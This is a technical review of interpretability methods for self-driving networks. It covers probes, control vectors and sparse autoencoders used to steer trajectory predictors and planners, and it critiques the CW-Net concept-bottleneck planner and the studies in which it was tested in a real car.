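The attribution studies can show that a predictor relied on the parked van, but not what the network computed about it. Other researchers look for a direction in the network's hidden states that corresponds to something a person can name, such as speed. They then push the hidden state along that direction and check whether the network predicts faster motion. If it does, the direction helps explain the network's forecasts and gives some control over them.

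Two experiments give a good idea of what the approach can currently do. In one, researchers steered trajectory predictors, and in the other, they steered an end-to-end driving network.

### Linear probes

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three transformer-based trajectory predictors, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. Each hidden state in these models has 128 numbers. They first sorted road users' past motion into classes a person would recognise. A road user below 25 km/h counts as slow, and one above 50 km/h counts as fast. One whose heading changes by less than 15 degrees in total counts as going straight. Other classes describe acceleration and the type of road user.

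A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads such a class from a hidden state. For a hidden state $h$, it computes one score for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_c=w_c^\top h+b_c$$

Training adjusts only the probe's parameters $w_c$ and $b_c$ and does not change the predictor. Because the probe only computes weighted sums, high accuracy means that the hidden state already separates the classes cleanly.

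On Waymo data, the probe for RedMotion identified the speed class correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with about 62% for always answering "slow". The probe for road-user type was correct more than 99% of the time, and the probe for direction about 80%.

These results are not very surprising, because a predictor receives the target's speed as an input, and the part of RedMotion that Taş and Wagner probed processes only the target's own past motion. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information it finds, because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the forecast. To test whether the network uses it, Taş and Wagner had to change the hidden state.

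### Fitting a control vector

A control vector is a direction that researchers add to a hidden state to change the output. To fit one for speed, Taş and Wagner paired hidden states from slow road users with hidden states from fast ones and subtracted each slow one from its fast partner. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among these differences. With the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$, the control vector is

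$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\;v^\top\,\mathrm{cov}(D)\,v$$

To steer a forecast, they add the vector to the hidden state at every past time step:

$$h_{\text{steered}}=h+\tau v$$

The operator chooses the setting $\tau$. Positive values push towards "fast" and negative values towards "slow". Steering adds about 1 millisecond to a forecast that takes 50. The researchers fitted three more vectors in the same way: from decelerating to accelerating, from left to right, and from pedestrian to vehicle. (It is also possible to skip the pairs. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) takes the weights of a trained probe, rescales them and uses them as the steering direction.)

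The subtraction is somewhat crude, because a single number in a hidden state often takes part in several unrelated features. Taş and Wagner therefore tried to separate the features first with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features and then reconstructs it:

$$s=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr)\qquad\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b_{\text{dec}}$$

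Here $s$ lists how active each feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to represent each hidden state with as few features as possible. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the trained autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, and warns that its features may not be exhaustive.

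The researchers then took the differences between fast and slow examples in terms of $s$, applied principal component analysis to them, and used the decoder to turn the result back into a vector of 128 numbers:

$$v'=\text{PCA}(s_{\text{fast}}-s_{\text{slow}})\qquad v=W_{\text{dec}}\,v'+b_{\text{dec}}$$

(Adding the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is slightly odd, since it would cancel out in a difference between two decoded hidden states.) After this step, the vehicle wouldn't need to run the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 128 features gave the best results. Taş and Wagner did not name or examine those features individually, so the word "speed" comes entirely from the classes they had defined beforehand.

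### One control with three names

With the refined speed vector, a setting of −50 makes RedMotion's forecasts on Waymo data roughly 50% slower, and the relationship between setting and speed change stays close to linear from −50% to +50%. The correlation was 0.993, only slightly higher than the 0.988 for the plain vector, which doesn't use the autoencoder.

The angles between the refined vectors are less encouraging. In a space with 128 dimensions, two random directions are almost always within about 15 degrees of a right angle, and these angles are far outside that range. The last column below shows how far a push of length 1 along one vector moves the hidden state along the other.

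| Pair of control vectors | Angle | Movement along the other |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 9.5° | 0.99 |
| Speed and road-user type | 7.8° | 0.99 |
| Acceleration and road-user type | 7.0° | 0.99 |
| Speed and direction | 120.6° | −0.51 |
| Acceleration and direction | 122.9° | −0.54 |
| Road-user type and direction | 125.8° | −0.58 |

The plain vectors for speed, acceleration and type are similarly close, with angles of 7 to 12 degrees between them. Pushing a hidden state towards "fast" therefore pushes it almost as far towards "accelerating" and "vehicle". Taş and Wagner expected some of this, since vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But an operator who wants to correct only a cyclist's speed has no separate control for it. Removing the part of the type vector that it shares with speed would leave about 14% of the type vector's length.

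Direction isn't fully separate from speed either, because a push towards "right" also moves the hidden state about half as far towards "slow". In one scene with a car turning left, pushing towards "left" made the car speed up in the forecast, and a strong push towards "right" made it stand still. Taş and Wagner suggest that the second push cancelled the left turn in the car's past, so the network treated the car as stationary. If the angles are similar for that scene's dataset, a simpler explanation is that the push towards "left" was also partly a push towards "fast", and the push towards "right" partly a push towards "slow".

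The speed vector also depends on the examples used to compute it. When the researchers paired moderate speeds with high ones, instead of low with high, the correlation between setting and speed change fell from 0.993 to 0.355. If the network stored speed along a single direction, the choice of pairs should matter much less. The vector may largely capture the difference between road users that are barely moving and those that are under way.

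The method also worked much less well on Argoverse 2. For a RedMotion model trained on that data, the plain vector reached an R² of 0.275, against 0.969 on Waymo. R² here seems to compare the curve with a fixed reference line rather than a fitted one, so it also penalises a straight curve with the wrong scale. One other autoencoder produced an almost perfectly straight curve but an R² of −0.057. The correlation, which ignores scale, fell less, from 0.988 to 0.877. A more basic fault is that no setting of the Argoverse vector could reduce speed by more than 3%.

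Taş and Wagner link this to the probes, which identified the speed class correctly only 75.3% of the time on Argoverse 2. They also point to differences between the datasets. By their classification, 24% of road users in Argoverse 2 are moving backwards, compared with 4% in Waymo. About half of the road users in Argoverse 2 are stationary, so I suspect many of the "backwards" ones are parked cars with slightly noisy speed measurements.

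Large settings can also make forecasts unrealistic. Wagner later tried settings from −200 to 200 and measured how winding the forecast paths became, dividing each path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends. A U-turn scores about 1.6. At strongly negative settings, pedestrians' forecasts scored above 2, which he considers unrealistic. He recommends checking every steered forecast for winding paths and sudden changes in acceleration. A simple cut-off on this score wouldn't be enough for pedestrians, though, because real pedestrians' paths in the Waymo data average 1.87.

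### The halved-speed test

To show a practical use, Taş and Wagner simulated a place where people drive more slowly by stretching the first half of each recorded future in the Waymo validation data over the full 8 seconds, which halves the speed. They then steered a RedMotion model trained on normal traffic.

| Setting | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.271 m | 4.617 m | 58.0% |
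| −30 | 1.685 m | 2.870 m | 22.4% |
| −50 | 1.174 m | 1.798 m | 23.6% |
| −70 | 1.808 m | 2.035 m | 30.2% |

The improvement is large, and even a badly chosen setting helps. This shows that the speed vector has a useful effect on the forecasts across a whole dataset.

This result is much weaker evidence that the method would help in a new town, because the researchers halved all the speeds and then applied a control they had calibrated to halve speeds. A real move to another town would also affect following distances, junctions and the behaviour of cyclists, and wouldn't slow everyone by the same proportion.

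The test also leaves the past motion unchanged, so a car that approaches at 10 metres per second drops to 5 the moment the forecast begins, without braking. In a town where people drive slowly, the car would already have been slow during the 1.1 seconds of history that the predictor receives, and an ordinary forecast might have been nearly right.

The experiment leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to stretch the predictor's normal forecast in time, exactly as the researchers stretched the recordings. This requires no access to hidden states and might do just as well on this test.

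Steering could still be better where a change of speed ought to change the route. In one Waymo scene, the model forecast a right turn, and steering it towards "fast" also moved the forecast onto a different route that fitted the lanes. That may be sensible, since a fast car is less likely to be about to turn, but an operator who meant to change only the speed would have changed the route too.

### Sparse features in an end-to-end planner

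Taş and Wagner started with named concepts and looked for directions that matched them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) instead extracted the features first and named them afterwards, using a planner they had built for the purpose, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS).

SMTS receives one front camera image, the car's own motion over the past 4 seconds, and a route intent ("left", "straight" or "right"). A pretrained image network with fixed weights turns the image into a grid of vectors. The past motion and the intent enter only through a single query vector of 384 numbers, because a planner can score well on recorded data from past motion alone. Four transformer blocks then update the query with information from the image. The network uses the final query to produce 50 candidate paths for the next 5 seconds, estimates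 the error of each and selects the one with the lowest estimated error.

The simple design had an average error of 1.40 metres on difficult Waymo scenes, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three other planners.

Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the query after each block and concentrated on the last one. They used the TopK variant, which doesn't charge for active features. It keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

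$$z=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\tilde x,\,k)\bigr)\qquad\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the query after centring and scaling. The autoencoder has 384 features, of which at most 24 can be active in any scene. TopK sets this limit directly, but some features may never rank in the top 24 and so never learn. An extra loss term trains those features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

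### Recovering an input

To name the features, Gagvani and colleagues grouped those that tend to be active in the same scenes. They linked any two features whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35 and treated each connected group as a cluster. This produced four clusters, which they labelled from the 50 scenes in which each was most active: slow driving straight ahead (64 features), slow left turns (36), fast driving straight ahead (34) and slow right turns (27). Another clustering method gave 94.3% of features the same label.

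They then assigned each validation scene to its most active cluster. The cluster's label matched the route intent in 98.3% of scenes, although the clustering had not used the intent.

But the intent is an input to SMTS, so when the researchers find "left" four blocks later, they are recovering something they gave the network. This is a reasonable check that the autoencoder can isolate something known to be there, but it doesn't show that the network has inferred anything about the road. The same applies to whether the car is fast or slow, because the past motion that reveals this is also an input.

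The overall accuracy is high partly because most scenes show straight driving. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Combined with the overall figure, these imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes are straight, so always answering "straight" would be right that often. The clusters do considerably better, but they miss about one right turn in seven.

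To find out how much the image matters, Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 images through the network with all three intents and two past motions, one stationary and one at a steady 6 metres per second. They then estimated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Intent alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent combined with past motion | 16.9% |
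| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image combined with intent, past motion or both | 18.5% |

The image therefore plays some part in about a third of the variation, and the rest comes from the intent and the past motion. The exact shares depend on the cases used in the test. A stationary car and a moving one are very different, and a wider or narrower range of cases would have changed the shares. Still, these features respond mostly to information that an engineer could read directly from the planner's inputs.

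### Editing the image and steering the features

Edited images give better evidence about what the camera contributes. Gagvani and colleagues used a chain of AI tools to detect the objects in a scene, propose one suitable edit and redraw the image. They kept the past motion and intent fixed, so only the picture changed. They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 with a green light changed to red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

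In one example, turning the light red strongly shifted a few features and changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, the editing tool added a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted some parked cars, so any change in the features could have come from the missing cars. In a third, a clear new stop sign barely shortened the path.

To steer SMTS, the researchers increased one feature at a time:

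$$z_i'=\max(0,\;z_i+\alpha s_i)$$

The number $s_i$ reflects how much feature $i$ normally varies, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the feature is changed, up to 2. They decoded the changed features back into a query and ran the rest of the planner. Some features worked well for steering the planner. At $\alpha = 2$, feature 137 increased braking by about 0.7 standard deviations, and braking increased in all 64 test scenes.

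If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, strengthening that feature should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues tested this on the features that responded most to the three image edits that ought to make a car stop. The visual response and the braking effect had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so the visual response accounts for about 3% of the variation in braking effect. The researchers call the agreement positive but moderate, but "weak" would be fairer, because for most features, what they respond to in the image is a poor guide to how they affect the car.

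Cluster labels aren't a dependable guide either. Feature 137, the best brake control, belongs to the cluster for fast driving straight ahead, and the cars in that cluster's typical scenes brake slightly less than average. An engineer going by the label would probably have expected the opposite effect. (It may be that the feature means something like "fast, so there is speed to lose", but that is a guess made after seeing the result.)

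### A smaller error, with or without names

The last experiment on SMTS tested whether the features could improve the planner. Gagvani and colleagues trained an adapter, an add-on network that receives the sparse features and corrects the estimated error of each candidate path. The 50 candidates stay the same, but the planner may choose a different one. The researchers also trained two control versions of the adapter.

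| Input to the adapter | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| Sparse features | 3.44% |
| The original hidden state | 2.74% |
| An encoder of the same size, trained from scratch for this task | 2.86% |

A 3.44% reduction in an average error of 1.40 metres is about 5 centimetres. An adapter without the pretrained sparse features reduces the error by 4 of those 5 centimetres. The remaining centimetre may be a real advantage, but Gagvani and colleagues give only one result per adapter, so we can't tell how much of it is due to chance in training.

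The adapter uses all 384 sparse features, including the unnamed ones, so no one had to understand a feature to get the improvement. The improvement is evidence that the features contain useful information in a convenient form, but it does not show whether a person can interpret them or use them to control the car.

### What a name leaves out

Taş and Wagner's method can find only what someone has defined in advance. They defined speed and direction but not "beside a parked van", so their vectors can't help explain why a predictor underestimated the chance that a cyclist would swing out. Wagner mentions intentions and compliance with traffic rules as possible extensions. The autoencoder of Gagvani and colleagues could in principle contain a feature for the van without anyone defining it, but their clusters include only 161 of the 384 features, and the rest have no label.

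In both cases, the most clearly named quantities are ones the network receives as inputs. But engineers diagnosing a bad forecast mostly need to know what the network inferred from those inputs.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, came closer to this when they applied sparse autoencoders to two other end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS scores candidate paths separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other qualities, so the researchers could trace which features affected which score. Features that respond to a car directly ahead influenced the traffic-light score, probably because a car stopped close in front often means a red light. A developer would want to know this, because the shortcut will fail when the car ahead has stopped for some other reason or when there is no car ahead.

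They also report that switching off features associated with errors improved driving scores without retraining, which is closer to a repair than anything in the other two experiments. But inserting an autoencoder changes the planner even when no features are altered. The driving score was 0.497 with an autoencoder that reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the hidden states, and 0.552 with one that reproduced 99.2%. The small part that an autoencoder fails to reproduce can evidently affect driving.

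The names given to features may also stop applying when a model is retrained. Gagvani and colleagues trained their autoencoders with one random seed on one trained copy of SMTS. Jost and colleagues found that copies of the same predictor relied on different road users, so another copy of SMTS might well have different features, and engineers would have to name them again after each retraining. A concept layer partly avoids this problem by fixing the names before training.

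Another option is to edit a predicted path on a map, which people can read without having to name a hidden direction. Wagner's later predictor, RetroMotion, first forecasts each road user separately and then uses those forecasts to produce joint ones. An operator can replace a first-stage forecast with a crude left turn, and the second stage adapts it to the scene. This raised the score for staying on the road from 0.64 to 0.85 and reduced the rate of overlaps with other road users from 0.23 to 0.18.

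### From a shifted forecast to a moving car

Both experiments are open-loop, so they show only that a push changes a forecast or a planned path.

Steering a predictor affects the car through the planner, so a change that looks cautious can have the opposite effect. Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. Someone has set the speed control to −50 because people in this town drive slowly, and the predictor now forecasts that the oncoming car will take 8 seconds to arrive. If the turn takes 5 seconds, the planner may decide to go. If most people in the town do drive slowly, this setting could reduce the predictor's average error and still cause a crash with someone who drives faster.

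SMTS outputs the car's own path, so there is no separate planner, but the car's movement would still change the next image and record of past motion the model receives. Gagvani and colleagues tested each feature in the scenes where it was naturally most active. If feature 137 makes a fast car slow down, the car soon leaves the conditions in which the feature was tested, and they did not measure the effect of the same intervention after that. They acknowledge that an open-loop evaluation can't show how their interventions would work under feedback.

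Steering can survive a closed-loop test, at least in simulation. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Centroid Steering*, worked with a driving model that receives camera images and a command such as "turn left", and sometimes follows the traffic instead of the command. They averaged the hidden states for each command, subtracted the average over all commands, and added a small multiple of the result while the model drove:

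$$z_{\text{steered}}=z+\gamma(\mu_{\text{command}}-\mu_{\text{all}})$$

On 220 simulated routes, the success rate rose from 65.8% to 71.2%, averaged over three training seeds. A small $\gamma$ of 0.1 worked best. At 0.3, the success rate was 68.2%.

This is good evidence that adding a fixed vector can improve actual driving, but the control is modest because the vector only reinforces a command the model already receives. Hu and colleagues also retrained the model with the command missing from 30% of examples, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the vector and the retraining. The definition of controllability used here excludes retraining, so only the vector's effect counts.

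Robotics researchers have taken steering further, perhaps because a robot arm is safer to experiment on than a car. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) steers models that turn images and instructions into arm movements. In simulation, strengthening parts of the network associated with "fast" produced movements about 28% larger on average than strengthening those associated with "slow". The researchers also ran trials on a physical arm and compared their steering with pushes in random directions and with adding a word to the instruction. Neither driving experiment compared its steering with random pushes of the same size, a test that would show how much of the effect depends on the direction.

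*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that fixed pushes of this kind make robots worse at their tasks, so a larger movement isn't necessarily a better one. The researchers instead used a feedback controller, a tool from control engineering, to measure the effect of the push and continuously adjust its strength. Their best controller steered the robot as intended and kept its task performance above that of the unsteered robot, but they had to train it separately for each task and tested only a few concepts.

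A vehicle could do something similar with the speed vector. It could compare its forecasts from a few seconds ago with what the road users then did, and adjust $\tau$ to match, separately for each road user if necessary. Taş and Wagner used one fixed $\tau$ for all road users. They could choose it correctly because they had halved the speeds themselves.

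## A concept layer tested in a real self-driving car

Steering a finished network requires searching its hidden states for a direction that represents "speed", and that direction may also represent "vehicle". Another approach is to add a layer in which every number has a name from the start, and to have the network make its final decision from those numbers alone. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added such a layer to a planner and tested it in a real car. The researchers, from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, call the method CW-Net, for "concept-wrapper network".

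CW-Net explains why an automated vehicle chose its own path, rather than why a model predicts that a cyclist will swing out. It is still relevant to predictors because the planner it explains, like a predictor, scores several candidate paths, though it follows the best one instead of giving each a probability. Kenny and colleagues' diagram of the driving software also shows perception feeding the planner directly, with no separate predictor, so any anticipation of other road users' movements has to happen inside the planner.

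The researchers posted a first version of the paper in November 2024, and Nature published a later one on 2 September 2026. Most of the detailed measurements here come from the 2024 version. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the Nature version, which also uses data from public roads around Las Vegas. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, adds that the planner was early and experimental, with "notable gaps". That makes it a good subject for a study of explanations, but the company's current cars may not share its faults.

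### Replacing the scoring layer

The original planner takes as input the scene context $s$, which contains a list of road users, the map and the car's route. A network $H$ converts $s$ into a scene encoding $h$, and a network $G$ generates the candidate paths $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k$. A third network, $E$, combines $h$ with each candidate $\tau_i$ to produce a hidden state vector $z_i$. The final layer, $R$, converts $z_i$ into a score.

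Kenny and colleagues had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that searches for a scoring rule under which the human's choices score highest. A high score therefore means a path resembles what a human driver would do in that situation.

To make CW-Net, they removed $R$ and put two layers in its place. A concept classifier $C$ turns $z_i$ into a set of concept scores $c_i$, one for each type of driving situation on a fixed list. "Approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist" are on it. A new scoring layer $R'$ then computes the path's score from the concept scores and nothing else. The car follows the path

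$$\hat\tau=\tau_{\hat\imath}\qquad\text{where}\qquad\hat\imath=\arg\max_{i}\;R'\bigl(C(E(h,\tau_i))\bigr)$$

Training changes only the two new layers. The classifier learns from labelled scenes, and the scoring layer learns to pick the path that the original planner would have picked. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contains 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts. $H$, $G$ and $E$ stay frozen (their weights don't change), so a company could add such a layer to a planner it already has without retraining the expensive parts of the network.

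### What "causally faithful" covers

While the car drives, a dashboard shows the chosen path's concept scores as percentages. Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful because every decision passes through the concept scores, which are the scoring layer's only input.

This is an advantage over post hoc explanations, but the percentages alone don't explain the choice, because the planner compares paths and the dashboard shows the scores of only one. Suppose the scoring layer computes a weighted sum of the concepts, with weights of +2 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and −1 for "close to another vehicle", and there are two paths to choose from.

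| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The car stops, and the dashboard shows 80% and 70%. The car stops because the two paths differ by 0.20 on one concept, a difference the dashboard doesn't show the driver. The other concept, closeness to another vehicle, doesn't affect the choice because it lowers both paths' scores equally.

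The same arithmetic limits how much control the concepts could give an engineer. Raising "close to cyclist" to 100% for every path would add the same amount to every score and leave the choice unchanged. To make the car give a cyclist more room, the engineer would have to raise the concept for only some paths or change the scoring layer's weights. Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net as a source of information for people, not as a way of steering the car.

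The guarantee also applies only to the modified planner. If a company kept using the original scoring layer to plan and ran the concept classifier in parallel, the percentages would be a post hoc explanation. One of the three tests in the car used this kind of parallel setup.

### Driving well with inaccurate concepts

The researchers first ran both planners in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded city driving. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at pulling away from a stop. CW-Net scored within 1% of the original on every measure.

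The concept classifier did much worse. On scenes it had not trained on, the 2024 version gives a mean accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. If the car were close to a cyclist in 100 scenes, a classifier with those averages would flag 77 of them. It would also flag about 258 scenes with no cyclist nearby.

Individual concepts may be better or worse than the average. Rare concepts tend to have low precision, because even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber the true cases. But an accuracy of 54% suggests that rarity doesn't fully explain the low precision.

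The 2024 figures don't support MIT News's claim that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The supplementary results of the Nature version also show classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

The car drives as well as before, which is odd because its scoring layer receives only a set of concepts that the classifier often gets wrong. The car may still drive well because the concept scores contain more information than their names suggest.

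### Leakage

CW-Net is a concept bottleneck model, a type of model that first predicts named concepts and then makes its final prediction from them. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) say these models are known to suffer from information leakage, in which a model uses unintended information in the concept scores.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* explains this with an animal classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts alone can't be used to distinguish them. But the concept predictor can learn to score fur slightly above tail when the picture shows a cat, and tail slightly above fur when it shows a dog. The final layer then identifies the animal by which score is higher. The model is accurate, but anyone who reads its explanation will wrongly think it recognised a dog by its fur and tail.

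Something similar can be expected in CW-Net, because its labels describe types of scene, while the planner has to choose between paths within one scene. If the classifier gave every candidate path the same correct label, all of them would get the same score and the planner could not choose between them. Training must therefore encode differences between the paths in the concept scores.

Some of those differences fit the concept names well. A path that passes 50 centimetres from a parked van is closer to another vehicle than one that leaves two metres. But suppose one path is better than another only because it is smoother, and no concept covers smoothness. The classifier could give the smooth path 31.4% on "close to another vehicle" and the jerky one 31.2%, and the scoring layer could learn to use that gap, even though the dashboard would show 31% for both.

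I can't tell from the published scores how much leakage occurs. A model can leak a little and still give useful explanations. An easy test would be to round every concept to yes or no before it reaches the scoring layer, then run nuPlan again. Many paths would tie, so some loss in performance is inevitable. If the driving failed completely, the choice between paths must have depended on fine detail that the concepts' names don't describe.

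*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* sets two conditions for a faithful explanation in this type of model: the model must detect the concepts accurately, and the concept scores must contain only what their names mean. At 23% precision, CW-Net falls far short of the first condition, and the second (no leakage) is untested. Kenny and colleagues use "causally faithful" in a weaker sense, to mean that the displayed numbers produced the decision, which is true by design. But drivers read the concept names, and a name can be wrong even when its number did cause the decision.

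### Parked cars and a traffic cone

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in one of Motional's cars and drove it on a closed course and a private lot. A safety driver sat at the wheel, ready to take over, while a support engineer set the destinations and a researcher directed the tests. The dashboard showed the concept percentages next to a map of the detected objects and the planned path.

The car kept stopping just short of a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed a high value for the concept "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over, moved the car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The concept's value fell and the car drove off.

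This result is good evidence against the driver's first guess. It is weaker evidence for the concept because this test used the parallel variant, in which the concept scores did not influence the path. The scores could still be a useful sign of what the planner was responding to. Across all the tests, the concept's value was related to the car's speed, and a threshold fitted to that relationship correctly predicted when the car would stop and start in this test. But moving the car also changed its position on the road and its view of the scene, and any of these changes could have freed it.

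At another spot, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. They aligned the two runs in time and measured the distance between their curves, where zero means identical. The distance was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

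Removing the cone was the right experiment, and it showed that the cone was not the cause. Kenny and colleagues go further and conclude that the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle. They found that, across their tests, the car tended to slow down when the stopped-vehicle concept rose above 50%.

Alternatively, the concept may have peaked partly because the planner was already favouring a path that stopped, for a reason unrelated to vehicles. The classifier's input $z_i$ describes the candidate path as well as the scene. In the training data, human drivers presumably slow down in scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", so a path that comes to a halt is a strong clue to the label. Giving the classifier the same stopping path on an empty road would test this explanation. If the concept rose there too, "this path stops" would be a more accurate name for it.

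The CW-Net paper partly answers this. It accepts that no vehicle was there, but argues that the explanation is still faithful to the planner, since a mistaken detection is what made the car stop. It also concedes that CW-Net can't explain why the planner matched the scene to that concept. PW-Net, an earlier method by the same researchers, compared each situation with specific example scenes, which an engineer could look at. CW-Net uses general types instead, which the paper considers more robust, and the paper suggests combining the two methods.

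The display was useful to the engineers even though the name was only roughly right. Within minutes it led the team to a second hypothesis, which they could test by picking up a cone. Tomov reports that the explanation helped the researchers understand the fault and eventually resolve it.

### The cyclist missing from the planner's input

The cyclist test is the most interesting of the three because the car made no visible mistake. The researchers asked the driver to approach a cyclist and switch on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1% throughout.

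The driver gradually noticed this and started switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and planned paths that would have hit the rider. The car's built-in rule-based systems overruled the planner and stopped the car. MIT News describes this as an emergency braking procedure that triggered when the car got too close.

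The backup worked on this occasion, but it also hid the planner's fault. Anyone judging the planner by the car's behaviour would have counted every run as a success, and the planner would have kept producing paths through cyclists until a cyclist approached at a speed or angle the backup could not handle.

The driver could tell from the low reading that something was wrong, but not what had caused it. The classifier has a recall of 77%, so it misses many situations that the planner may be handling well, and the low value for "close to cyclist" could have been a fault in the classifier alone. The 2024 version attributes the problem to missing input features in one place, but in another it suggests that the training data had too few cyclists or that the training loss was ineffective. The Rundown, drawing on the Nature version, gives the missing inputs as the reason. Engineers had to examine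 the planner and the backup separately to establish this.

The test also contradicts the claim in Tomov's account that "if the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." The car braked for the cyclist without a concept triggering it. CW-Net explains only what the planner chose, and other components can also brake the car. A dashboard for drivers would be less misleading if it also showed when the backup had taken over.

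### Did the explanations correct people's beliefs?

To test whether other people would react as the safety driver had, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three incidents online for 120 people. One group saw what CW-Net had displayed, while the other saw a generic explanation so that both had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for instance that the car had stopped because of the cone.

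Average agreement was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 in the group that saw the CW-Net explanations. The difference, about 1.6 standard deviations, is very large for a study of this kind and very unlikely to be due to chance. Opinions also varied nearly twice as much in the CW-Net group, so some of its members probably kept the mistaken belief.

The study shows that the explanations persuade people, which is a fairly narrow result. If a display reads "approaching stopped vehicle", people will naturally put less blame on a cone, and they would probably do so even if the display were wrong. To show that people benefit from the explanations being *faithful*, the study would have needed a third group that saw plausible but false concepts, and some incidents in which the driver's first guess was right.

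That second gap matters because the researchers chose incidents "in which the explanations proved beneficial". In all three, the driver was wrong and the display was useful. They don't count the stops where the driver was right and the display indicated something else, and a classifier with 23% precision could produce many of those. Trusting the display at such a stop would mislead a driver who had been right.

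The studies in the Nature version use a better measure because they test whether people can anticipate what the vehicle will do. The Rundown describes two of them, one with nine Motional experts and 30 people without expertise, and another with 99 participants who remained after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. The second study compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. People predicted the vehicle's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. This result is harder to attribute to persuasion alone, since a misleading explanation should make predictions worse.

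The 99-person study used recordings that Motional made on public roads in Las Vegas while a human drove the car. This was therefore an open-loop test of the planner, although the car was in real traffic. The tests in which CW-Net drove the car took place on private ground.

### Time to read a percentage

In the three car tests, the driver repeated each approach several times with a researcher in the car, and in the cyclist test noticed the low reading only over a number of runs. None of the tests reproduced the situation MIT News uses to introduce the research, in which a car brakes inexplicably in front of an emergency vehicle and somebody inside has to react fast. At 10 metres per second, a driver who spends two seconds reading a row of percentages travels 20 metres without properly watching the road.

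According to The Rundown, the CW-Net team acknowledges on its project page that the system is a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. The team also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display would have to avoid distracting drivers. Nobody has shown that the display reduces crashes.

CW-Net looks more useful to test engineers than to drivers, because engineers can stop the car and think. Kenny emphasises this use, telling MIT News that real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment". Engineers can also tolerate false alarms much better, since a wrong hypothesis only means another run on the test track.

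### What a predictor would need

A concept layer for a predictor could sit in the same place, between the hidden state of each candidate path and its probability. The concepts would describe the other road user, for example "passing a parked vehicle" or "giving way". Labels might be easier to obtain than for a planner, because the recording shows what that road user did next.

Preserving performance would be harder in a predictor, because the planner acts on all of its probabilities and they all have to be right, whereas CW-Net only has to pick the same winning path as the original planner. More information would have to pass through the concept scores, which would make leakage more likely. There would also be a separate set of concepts for every road user, far more than anybody could read while driving.

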